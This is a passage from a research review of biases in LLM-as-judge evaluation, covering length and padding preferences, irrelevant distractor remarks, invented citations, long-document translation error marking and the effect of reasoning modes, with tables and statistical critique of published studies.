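$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2391}} \approx 0.020.$$

The typical value, ignoring the sign, would be about 0.016. With mismatched codes, every pair on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders cancels exactly. Only the share $f$ of pairs on which the order changes the verdict contributes anything, and the standard deviation shrinks to about

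$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2391}} \approx 0.006,$$

using the average share that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench. The typical value would then be about 0.005. The 21 published values average 0.003, and the largest is 0.010.

The judges all saw the same pairs, so chance in the choice of pairs could have pulled many of their correlations towards zero together. But even judges that agree on nine verdicts in ten would usually differ by about 0.01, which is the whole range of the 21 values. This doesn't prove that the coding was wrong, but the published correlations look more like the result of a cancelled signal than of judges with no length bias, and they shouldn't count as evidence that the bias has gone. The recommendation to stop giving verbosity bias a prominent place when validating judges is premature.

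Norman and colleagues warn that their result doesn't prove the problem is solved, because they used a single prompt. They also switched off or restricted the newer models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the figures don't describe those models in normal use.

### Elaboration instead of repetition

All five judges in *Judging the Judges* also appear in that larger study, but the two sets of results are very different. The paper's expansion test ran between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expanded answers, which averaged 178 words, about 2.8 times the originals' average of 64. Judges could call a tie. A positive score means the judge favours the longer answer.

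| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Step-by-step prompt with scoring criteria | Correlation in Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

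With the minimal prompt, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash both picked the longer answer far more often than the shorter one, yet their correlations on MT-Bench were close to zero. Differences in quality between real answers could hide a length preference that is clear when the content is the same. But they would not push a correlation below the level of chance, so the conflict between the two results is another reason to distrust the correlations.

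The expansion test has only 50 pairs, so each score is uncertain by up to about 0.28 either way. Given that uncertainty, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are compatible with no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 also called a tie on 24% of a sample of MT-Bench pairs with the minimal prompt, compared with 3% or 4% for the other judges. A judge that often calls ties will tend to score near zero however it judges the remaining pairs.

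Scoring mistakes are easy to make here too. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. The first version of the paper scored verdicts by the position of the answers and concluded that every judge preferred concise answers. The current version still includes that conclusion in a list of main claims. The positive scores for Llama and the two Gemini models appeared only after the author matched each verdict to the answer that was actually longer.

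A short calculation shows how badly this can go wrong. The longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. If a scoring script assumed that the second answer was always the longer one, a judge that picked the longer answer every single time would score

$$\frac{16 - 34}{50} = -0.36,$$

which looks like a fairly strong taste for brevity. Even the corrected scores mix two things. In those 16 pairs the longer text is an ordinary answer and the shorter one a failed attempt to expand it, so preferring the longer one may be perfectly sensible.

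In the truncation test, the judges picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time with the minimal prompt. This shows that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reward a longer answer when the additional text is useful. The result adds little for Llama and the Gemini models. The paper argues that their preference for expanded answers can't be an effect of length alone, but a judge that looked only at length would get a perfect score on this test.

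The prompt also affects how much judges favour length. When *Judging the Judges* asked for step-by-step analysis, GPT-4o moved from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4 from −0.12 to +0.06. When the prompt also asked for scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, all five judges favoured the longer answer. A judge that looks neutral with one prompt may therefore favour length with another, so a label such as "prefers concise answers" applies only to a model with a particular prompt.

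### Differences between families

The expansion results don't follow the order of the judges' release dates. GPT-4o is the oldest of the five judges and was close to neutral with the minimal prompt, while the two Gemini models came out about a year later and favoured the longer answer. The gap between Llama and Claude Sonnet 4 is 0.56, much more than chance would explain. In 2025, the company that made a judge was a better guide to its length preference than its age was.

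All five judges in the 2026 comparison lean the same way, but to different degrees. When the better answer was padded, GPT-6.1 Sol's excess was 15 to 22 verdicts per 100 (95% interval) and Qwen3.8-27B's was 7 to 13, so the difference between them is real. The intervals for Claude Haiku 5.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 overlap. The test provides no evidence that a stronger model within a family reacts less to padding.

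Google's models may have gone from favouring longer answers in Gemini 2.5 Flash to penalising them in Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the two studies don't establish this because they lengthened answers differently. The 2025 study added elaboration and the 2026 study added repetition, and a single judge could easily favour the first and penalise the second. GPT-4o is the only model tested in both studies, and it was nearly neutral in each. Running the 50 expanded pairs on the five newer judges would cost very little and would show whether they penalise length in general or only repetition.

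A new judge can still favor padded answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most of them are language models with additional training for this purpose. The accuracy of Clef Flash, one of the newest, falls from 92% to 86% when the worse answer is padded and rises to 97% when the better one is.

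Two of the other decision models start from Qwen3.8-27B, which makes them a useful comparison with that judge:

| Model built on Qwen3.8-27B | No padding (%) | Better answer padded (%) | Excess, better padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B itself | 97 | 87 | 10 |
| Clef | 99 | 93 | 6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 99 | 98 | 2 |

All three share a base model, yet the excess ranges from 2 to 10 verdicts per 100. Perplexity Decider comes close to ideal on this test, since padding hardly affects its verdicts in either position. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the decision models differ from Qwen3.8-27B in training and request format, and they give no explanation. But it does show that a judge built on this base model need not react strongly to padding.

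*One Bias After Another* found a similar reversal between DeBERTa and newer reward models, and suggested that developers had overcorrected their training data. The same may have happened with the 2026 judges, but this is a guess, because their training data is mostly secret.

The reversal changes how a judge's verdicts should be corrected for length. A fixed penalty on long answers, set to offset the preference for long answers in a judge like GPT-3.5 Turbo, would penalize a wordy answer a second time if the judge were GPT-6.1 Sol, which already marks it down in the verdict. Padding the better answer as well as the worse one in a few hundred pairs is enough to find out whether a particular judge favors or penalizes longer answers.

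## Are stronger judges less distracted by irrelevant content?

The standard distraction test adds an irrelevant remark outside both answers, whereas padding is part of an answer. A typical remark, from CALM, is "Assistant A loves eating pasta, especially pasta with homemade tomato sauce".

The remark could move a verdict either way. A judge might favour the named assistant just because the prompt draws attention to it, or it might read the remark as part of the answer and mark that answer down for rambling. If the two answers are close, any additional text might tip the choice. A fair test therefore has to attach the remark to each answer in turn, as with padding.

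### The first results

Koo and colleagues introduced the test for LLM judges in 2023 as part of CoBBLEr, their benchmark of six biases. They used irrelevant remarks, such as that an assistant likes oranges and apples, and measured the share of comparisons in which the judge sided with the named assistant.

| Parameters | Distraction score of each judge (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | GPT-4 0, ChatGPT 6, InstructGPT 54 | 20 |
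| 40 to 70 billion | LLaMA 1, Llama 2 3, Cohere 14, Falcon 40 | 15 |
| 12 to 13 billion | Vicuna 78, Alpaca 81, OpenAssistant 82 | 80 |
| Under 10 billion | Mistral 2, Koala 10, Baize 24, WizardLM 27, OLMo 46, MPT 52 | 27 |

In Koo and colleagues' results, distraction doesn't fall steadily as judges get larger. The smallest judges were much less distracted on average than the next size group, and Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, had a far lower distraction score than InstructGPT. Some of the low scores mean little, because LLaMA, Llama 2, Koala and OLMo often failed to give a valid verdict. Within the Llama 2 and Vicuna families, however, the larger versions were less distracted.

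The low scores are also hard to interpret because it is unclear what an undistracted judge would score. Koo and colleagues expected about 25%, but if a judge counts as distracted only when it picks the named assistant in both orders, that is the score for random guessing. A judge that ignored the remark and chose the same answer both times would score about 50% if the remark stayed with the same answer when the order changed, and 0% if it stayed with the same position. GPT-4's 0% is a good result only if the remark stayed with the same position.

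The high scores are easier to trust. When the prompt contained no remark, Vicuna picked the first answer in both orders in 32% of pairs and the last in 17%, so neither guessing nor a preference for one position explains its 78% score. Vicuna seems to have favored an assistant simply because the remark named it. It sided with the named assistant 81% of the time when the prompt claimed that 85% of people preferred that assistant, and 79% of the time when the claim was 0%. ChatGPT's figure fell from 86% to 0%, so its choices at least depended on the percentage claimed.

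Crowd workers were also distracted, scoring 35% on the distraction test, well below Vicuna but above GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Training can matter more than size. *Rate, Explain and Cite (REC)* (2024) reran CoBBLEr and found less overall bias in its own judges, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, than in Llama 3 70B, though that result pools distraction with the other biases.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues repeated the distraction test in CALM with six stronger judges and 439 pairs. The last column gives the excess calculated from their figures.

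| Judge | Same verdict, remark about better answer (%) | Same verdict, remark about worse answer (%) | Same verdict on repetition (%) | Excess per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 71.0 | 90.6 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 83.0 | 92.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 71.8 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 74.9 | 82.1 | 90.4 | 11.9 |
| GLM-4 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 88.4 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 85.1 | 91.5 | 3.7 |

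ChatGPT, the weakest of the six judges, was the most distracted. Among the other five, strength was a poor predictor of distraction, since GPT-4o did no better than Qwen2-72B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least distracted. GPT-4o changed more verdicts when the irrelevant remark was about the better answer, as one would expect if it marked down whichever answer was named. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more when the remark was about the worse answer, as if being named slightly helped an answer.

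Ye and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for possible sources of bias in judging prompts, and both identified the irrelevant remark every time. The remark still changed some of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts in the main test, which did not ask it to look for bias.

### The same remark in 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested the pasta remark on its two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. The control was a neutral note that says only that one of the assistants identifies as a software engineer. Accuracy here means agreement with the preference recorded in the original data.

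| Judge | Accuracy without remark (%) | Excess per 100, pasta remark | 95% interval | Excess per 100, neutral note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56 | 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 5 | 3 to 7 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76 | 1 | −1 to 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80 | 7 | 5 to 10 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 1 | −2 to 4 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72 | 4 | 1 to 7 | 2 |

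There is some evidence of improvement, though it is small and doesn't extend to every new model. Three of the new judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B) have intervals entirely below 5 verdicts per 100, while neither judge from 2024 does. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 2026, meets the study's threshold for a bias, an interval entirely above 5, and neither 2024 judge does.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is also tied for the highest accuracy of the seven, so a judge can be good at picking the better answer and still react to a remark about macarons. It reacted much less to the neutral note, so the presence of an added line doesn't fully explain its reaction. Hidden reasoning before the verdict doesn't clearly separate the judges either, since GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both used a little of it and are at opposite ends of the table.

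Judges seem to have become more distractible only if the changes on repetition are not subtracted. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 12% of its verdicts when the remark was added and Qwen3.8-27B changed 10%, compared with 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Qwen3.8-27B changes 9% of its verdicts when the test is simply repeated without the remark, so the remark accounts for almost none of its changes.

The two studies' results are not directly comparable. GPT-4o has an excess of 13.5 in CALM but 5 in the later study, which used the same version of the model. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures are 19 and 4. CALM ran its judges with more randomness, but by the earlier calculation this should make the excess smaller. Whatever the cause, comparing CALM's figure for GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol's would suggest a fall from 13.5 to 1, when the like-for-like fall is from 5 to 1.

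The remaining distraction seems to depend on the judge as much as on the prompt. When the pasta remark changed one 2026 judge's verdict, it also changed another's 14% of the time, compared with 8% when it left the first judge's verdict unchanged. For answers rewritten in an emotional tone, the figures are 81% and 10%. A vote among several different judges should therefore remove much of the distraction but little of the effect of tone.

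### Is the remark too easy to dismiss?

The pasta remark affects most of these judges about as much as the neutral note does, and the best judges barely react to either. Because strong judges score close to zero on this test, it is little help in ranking them. It also doesn't show how they would handle irrelevant material that looks relevant.

Counting only changed verdicts also misses some of the effect. When the pasta remark didn't change the verdict of the study's typed decision models, it still moved the probability of the named answer by more than 0.10 in roughly one prompt in twelve. On average, that probability fell by at most 0.06. These shifts hardly matter for a leaderboard, but they could matter when the probability is used as a reward.

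Text that bears on the decision can have a larger effect than text that doesn't. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites an earlier test of the decision model Jev, in which two unrelated sentences around the question changed 4.6% of its decisions and an observer's opinion changed 12.1%. The LLM judges of 2026 show a weaker version of this pattern. A claim that most people prefer the worse answer had an excess of 6 for both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 2 and 1 for the text about pasta. The claim's excess was 1 for GPT-6.1 Sol. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity isn't a measure of accuracy and that the claim didn't change its assessment. Over the whole test, though, the claim raised the share of Sonnet's verdicts for the supposedly popular answer by 8 points.

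Invented citations affected the judges most. The study added a made-up book, web address or quotation to one answer at a time, on 150 questions. One question lists the stages of a bird's life and asks for the last step. The answer, that the bird leaves its nest, came with either a page reference to a nonexistent book called *The Journey of Avian Life* or a quotation attributed to Nelson Mandela.

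| Judge | Accuracy, no citation (%) | Citation on worse answer (%) | Citation on better answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 75 | 48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 94 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71 | 90 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 87 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 89 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 88 | 31 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards the citation, GPT-4o penalises it, and all five newer judges penalise it more heavily. Padding produced the same shift from reward to penalty, but a smaller one. The citation changes GPT-6.1 Sol's scores the most, although that judge's scores changed the least on the pasta test.

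Unlike the irrelevant pasta text, though, an invented citation is a real fault in an answer, so a judge that detects it has good reason to prefer the other answer. According to the study, only genuine citations could show whether the penalty is a mistake. The result does establish that a near-zero score on the pasta test doesn't indicate how a judge will respond to added text that it treats as part of the answer.

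### When the distraction is the amount of text

Long documents can also be a source of irrelevant content, since most of the text has no bearing on the one sentence a judge is checking. Translation is a good place to study this because people have already marked the errors.

In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mark each faulty passage in a set of translations and grade its severity. Human annotators had already done this under a scheme called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). The translations were from English into German and Spanish and from Japanese into Chinese. The models judged three lengths of text: single segments of one or a few sentences (averaging 103 tokens, source and translation combined), whole documents (507 tokens) and random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

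The judges marked significantly fewer errors when they saw more text at once, even though the translations were identical at every length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 300 tokens of annotations for a whole document, but about 1,000 when it received the same document in segments. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o also ranked translation systems less accurately on longer text, agreeing less often with human annotators about which of two systems was better.

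The judges may have stopped early because they rarely write long replies. Domhan and Zhu note that 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens, and a full list of a document's errors often needs more. But showing the judges five worked examples of matching length hardly helped. Asking for an overall score hardly helped either, although the judge based that score on the errors it had just listed, so a short list would have affected the score too.

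Two remedies worked much better. In "focus sentence prompting", the judge still receives the full text but assesses one sentence at a time. The number of errors it marked stayed fairly stable as the text grew, especially for GPT-4o, and for long documents the passages it marked matched the human annotations more closely. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated examples of all three lengths also made the number of marked errors more consistent and kept its rankings accurate. The fine-tuned model marked fewer errors than the other methods on shorter texts, so a judge doesn't need to mark many errors to rank well.

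When focus sentence prompting directed the judge to a single sentence, irrelevant passages did little harm, even in the longest setting, where four of the five documents have nothing to do with that sentence. Judges seem to struggle with long inputs mainly because they have to assess everything at once. The method's drawbacks are that the judge has to process the document again for each sentence, though caching reduces this work, and that it can't penalise a translation that leaves out a whole sentence.

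There is no human baseline for this. The human annotations for the longer texts were made by joining the segment annotations, and people might also miss errors if they had to mark up five documents in one sitting.

### Too few errors or too many?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, seem to report the opposite problem. They took professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages, which they treat as free of errors, and extended each passage from one segment to five. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell for all four systems they tested. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as a directly prompted judge, it fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points out of 100, depending on the language. A minor error lowers the score by 4 points, so in the worst case the additional text lowered it by about as much as two minor errors.

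The two findings are compatible. Let $e(n)$ be the average number of errors a judge marks in $n$ segments that it sees together. Domhan and Zhu found that

$$e(n) < n\,e(1),$$

while Zhang and colleagues' result amounts to $e(n) > e(1)$ for text without errors. A judge that marks 0.4 errors in one clean segment and 1.2 in five together satisfies both. It invents more errors as the text grows, but fewer than it would have invented by reading the segments separately.

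Some of what Zhang and colleagues call length bias may therefore be false alarms adding up. A fall of 8.5 points over four added segments is about 2 points, or half a minor error, per segment. A judge with that rate of false alarms would produce the same fall even if length had no effect on how it scored each segment. Zhang and colleagues argue that the fall is too large to come from real imperfections in the translations. They are probably right, but a constant rate of false alarms could still explain it. Either way, adding up error penalties is unfair to long texts. When they trained a scoring model on errors per unit of length instead, its scores depended much less on length.

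In a pairwise comparison, the two effects would favor opposite answers. If a judge reads a long answer less thoroughly than a short one, it will miss more of the long answer's mistakes and may prefer it even without a preference for length itself. False alarms would count against the longer answer. Neither study tested this with LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues compared short and long translations of the same text, but only with two smaller models trained to score translations. On average, these models chose the shorter translation between 50% and 60% of the time.

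There is little evidence that stronger models are steadier with long material. Domhan and Zhu report that ranking accuracy fell for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o but not for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though Sonnet still wrote much shorter annotations for whole documents. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by as much as 8.5 points, while those of CometKiwi, an older and much smaller scoring model, fell by at most 5.6. Zhang and colleagues also compared three sizes of another scoring model, MetricX. For translations into English, the models chose the shorter version 49.6%, 50.5% and 51.1% of the time, from smallest to largest. Size made no difference there, but even the smallest model had hardly any bias.

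One clear advantage of large language models is that they can process the whole text. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) found that most specialised scoring models performed steadily until the source reached 256 tokens and then declined quickly, because many of them accept only 512 tokens of source and translation combined. A GPT-based judge had its largest lead over them on the longest texts.

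## Does reasoning before the verdict protect a judge?

A reasoning judge, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, can compare two answers claim by claim, detect that the longer one repeats itself, and identify a remark about pasta as irrelevant to the question. But each additional step could also pick up an irrelevant detail, and later steps may build on it.

Both could be true. Suppose that at each step a judge on the right track takes up an irrelevant remark with probability $a$, and a distracted judge drops it with probability $c$. After many steps, the chance that the judge is distracted approaches

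$$\frac{a}{a+c},$$

wherever it started. With $a = 0.02$ and $c = 0.18$, this is 10%. Reasoning would then help a judge whose first impression is wrong 30% of the time and harm one whose first impression is almost always right. Real reasoning is messier than this, but the calculation shows why results from easy and hard tasks could point in opposite directions.

### The same small model with reasoning on and off

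*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test on padding. It used three small Qwen3 models as judges, with their built-in thinking mode on and off and otherwise the same prompt. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, using pairs of chosen and rejected answers from the four categories of RewardBench. The table shows accuracy without and with thinking.

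| Judge | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking raised the largest judge's average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised it by 4.5 points and used 8.2 times as much. Even with thinking, the smallest judge stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety. Thinking also made the largest judge get a few pairs wrong that it otherwise got right. On hard chat, this happened on 4.0% of pairs, while thinking corrected its verdict on 22.5%.

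Jayarao and colleagues then tested the 4-billion-parameter judge for bias. To test padding, they had another model lengthen the rejected answer in pairs with a verifiable solution. To test distraction, they added a remark, such as that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter. In the padding test, 83.48% of verdicts stayed the same with thinking and 73.86% without it, averaged over the two categories.

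| Change | Hard chat, no thinking (%) | Hard chat, thinking (%) | Reasoning, no thinking (%) | Reasoning, thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 72.8 | 80.0 | 76.4 | 96.4 |
| Irrelevant remark added | 84.1 | 89.1 | 84.4 | 96.6 |
| Rejected answer padded | 59.5 | 71.9 | 88.3 | 95.1 |

Thinking made the verdicts steadier in every test, so some of its 10-point advantage may have nothing to do with padding. The study doesn't report how often verdicts change when the same comparison is repeated unchanged, so the excess change from padding can't be calculated. The irrelevant remark can serve as a rough substitute for that baseline. Averaged over the two categories, without thinking, padding changed 10.4 more verdicts per 100 than the remark did. With thinking, it changed 9.4 more. By that comparison, nearly all of the advantage is general steadiness. But on hard chat alone, thinking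 reduced the difference from 25 to 17, so it may give some specific protection against padding there. The comparison is crude because the padded pairs were a selected subset.

The paper also describes these figures as consistency in the text but as accuracy in the table's caption. Consistency is more plausible, since an accuracy of 88.3% after padding would be well above the judge's 77.1% on ordinary reasoning pairs. The difference matters because, if the figures were accuracies, padding would have lowered the thinking judge's accuracy by about 7 points on hard chat and the other judge's by less than 1.

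The test padded only the rejected answer, so it can't show whether thinking makes a judge harsher on good but wordy answers, and that harshness is the more common fault in 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* doesn't settle this because it asked every LLM judge for the same kind of short explanation. The separate study of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues doesn't settle it either, because they switched off or restricted built-in reasoning where they could.

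### An irrelevant sentence and the early reasoning models

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two early reasoning models with close relatives that don't reason first. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is based on. GPT-4o was a fifth judge. After the question they inserted a sentence such as "Answer B will go hiking this weekend", which named the better answer in one test and the worse answer in another. They used 100 answer pairs from each of four preference datasets and averaged the results over three runs.

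The effect was largest on a dataset called Emerton-DPO:

| Judge | Reasons first? | Accuracy, no remark (%) | Remark about better answer (%) | Remark about worse answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70 | 40 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 68 | 56 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| R1-70B | Yes | 78 | 74 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | No | 80 | 56 | 89 |

When the remark named the better answer, accuracy fell by 30 points for V3 and 12 for R1, and by 20 for Llama and 4 for R1-70B. On a second dataset, Orca-DPO, it fell by 20 points for V3 and 6 for R1, and by 16 for Llama and 1 for R1-70B. Most of these judges marked down whichever answer the remark named, but the reasoning models, R1 and R1-70B, did so less than V3 and Llama respectively.

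Wang and colleagues report that R1 fell by 18% on Emerton-DPO and contrast this with changes of no more than 4% on factual questions. The 18% is a relative drop (12 points out of 68), but the 4% is in percentage points, so the comparable figures are 12 points and at most 4.

The baselines are unreliable. The study measured each judge's accuracy on Emerton-DPO without a cue four times, once for each bias it tested, and the results ranged from 54% to 70% for V3 and from 64% to 78% for R1-70B. A fall of 4 points therefore means very little. Comparing the last two columns avoids this problem, because a judge that ignores the remark should score the same in both. The gap between them is 50 points for V3 and 26 for R1. For Llama it is 27 points, and for R1-70B it is 3 in the opposite direction. The reasoning models' advantage on this dataset is therefore probably real, but it doesn't extend to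 every comparison. On the other three datasets, R1 lost 5 or 6 points when the remark named the better answer, while GPT-4o lost 1 to 5.

The factual results are weaker evidence about judging because the model was answering questions rather than comparing two answers. The questions were multiple-choice, with ten options each, and covered maths, chemistry, history and psychology. R1 moved by at most 4 points in these tests and V3 by at most 8. R1 also answered far more questions correctly (97% in maths, against 57% for V3), so it had fewer uncertain answers for the remark to change.

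A judge can also learn to ignore the remark without a reasoning mode. On Truthy-DPO, another of the preference datasets, Llama scored 45% when the remark named the better answer and 73% when it named the worse one. Telling it to check its own reasoning for bias barely changed the scores (42% and 72%). Five worked examples of unbiased judging brought them to 59% and 58%, close to its 62% without any remark. Together, these last two changes mean that the remark had stopped mattering, although the first alone would look like an improvement and the second like a decline.

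### What the hiking remark did to R1's reasoning

Wang and colleagues reproduce an abridged chain of R1's reasoning to show how a remark can mislead the model. The question asks where a pear was at the beginning of a story, and the remark added to the prompt is that Answer A will go hiking this weekend. Answer A says in one sentence that the pear was in a red suitcase before someone moved it to a red bottle. Answer B quotes the story, reasons through it and gives the same location.

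R1 starts with the story, finds the relevant lines, and writes that the hiking remark "seems unrelated". But it then considers whether there is a typo and tries to make sense of the prompt's layout. It finally picks A, which the dataset marks as wrong. So a model can recognise that a detail is irrelevant and still keep reasoning about it.

The example is weaker evidence that the remark caused the verdict. Both answers are correct, and a reader could reasonably prefer the shorter one. R1 also chose the answer that the remark named, whereas on Emerton-DPO it tended to mark down the named answer. The paper doesn't show which answer R1 chose for this pair without the remark.

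In another example from the paper, R1 first judges that two answers contain the same facts. After reading that 90% of people prefer Answer A, it infers that it must be missing something, then finds that A offers more context after all. The extra reasoning produced a justification for the majority's choice.

### "Wait, let me think about it"

Wang and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek models favoured the later of two answers. On Emerton-DPO, R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came last. They suggested that reasoning models learn from texts where the conclusion follows the deliberation, so the second answer looks like the conclusion. To test this, they put the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers. The DeepSeek models then leaned further towards the later answer, an effect they call superficial reflection bias.

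V3 showed the same pattern, although it doesn't reason before its verdict. Even without the phrase, it preferred the later answer more strongly than R1 did. It was right 39% of the time when the better answer came first and 93% when it came last. The weakness may therefore come from training data that the DeepSeek models share, as the paper suggests for V3, rather than from reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with more judges. They used 500 pairs, always put the better answer first, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong when the phrase appeared. The last column gives the upper limit derived earlier for changes due to chance.

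| Judge | Accuracy without phrase (%) | Bias sensitivity rate for phrase (%) | Most that chance could cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.8 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4 | 11.9 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.8 | 11.4 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.6 | 8.7 | 24.4 |
| o4-mini | 79.6 | 8.5 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 7.1 | 13.0 |

Only Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, clearly reacted to the phrase. The scores of R1 and o4-mini could easily be due to chance, so this test gives no sign that reasoning judges are especially vulnerable. Qwen3-8B's low score may be misleading. The model reversed 46% of its correct verdicts when the better answer moved from first place to second, and such a strong preference for the first answer could cancel out a pull towards the later one.

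Zhou and colleagues conclude from their results on all 12 biases that strong reasoning makes judges more robust. The pooled rates are 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini, all far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 35.2%. But Kimi K2, a strong model that doesn't reason first, scored 12.4%, and it did better than both R1 and o4-mini on length. The difference they attribute to reasoning could therefore be mostly a difference between strong and weak models.

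### Judges trained to reason

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a judge to reason. The judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Which biases the judge learns to resist depends on the reward. *J1* (2025), which trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters this way, added a reward for picking the better answer in both orders. This reward directly targets position bias, but not length bias. *J4R* (2025) reports that judges trained by reinforcement learning still showed position bias on difficult pairs, changing their choice when the answers swapped places.

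Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B judge to resist their 12 biases, and varied the training to help separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the data. In most versions, the judge first imitated a small set of reasoning examples written by GPT-4o, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded the right verdict and penalized the wrong format.

| Training | Accuracy, original pairs (%) | Accuracy, with cues (%) | Bias sensitivity rate, all biases (%) |
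|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 |
| Reasoning examples, then ordinary pairs | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Verdict-only examples, then pairs with cues | 72.9 | 76.6 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning examples, then pairs with cues | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |

The training data evidently mattered more than the reasoning. Adding pairs with cues to the data lowered the rate from 20.7% to 10.8%, while starting from reasoning examples instead of bare verdicts lowered it by 3.5 points. The gain from reasoning examples also depended on which model wrote them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the teacher, the rate was 14.1%, almost the same as with no reasoning examples.

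The second column of accuracies may show a side effect. A judge that ignored the cues would be about equally accurate with and without them, but the judge in the last row gained 5 points when they were added. In its training data, cues in the text of an answer, such as extra length, always appeared in the rejected answer, so the judge may have learned to mark answers down for them, which the bias sensitivity rate can't detect.

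### Does more reasoning help or hurt?

Most of the evidence that long reasoning increases distraction comes from question answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant material. A typical question was how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with misleading statements about probabilities added. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time with little or no reasoning, but around 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. It often reached the simple answer while reasoning, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

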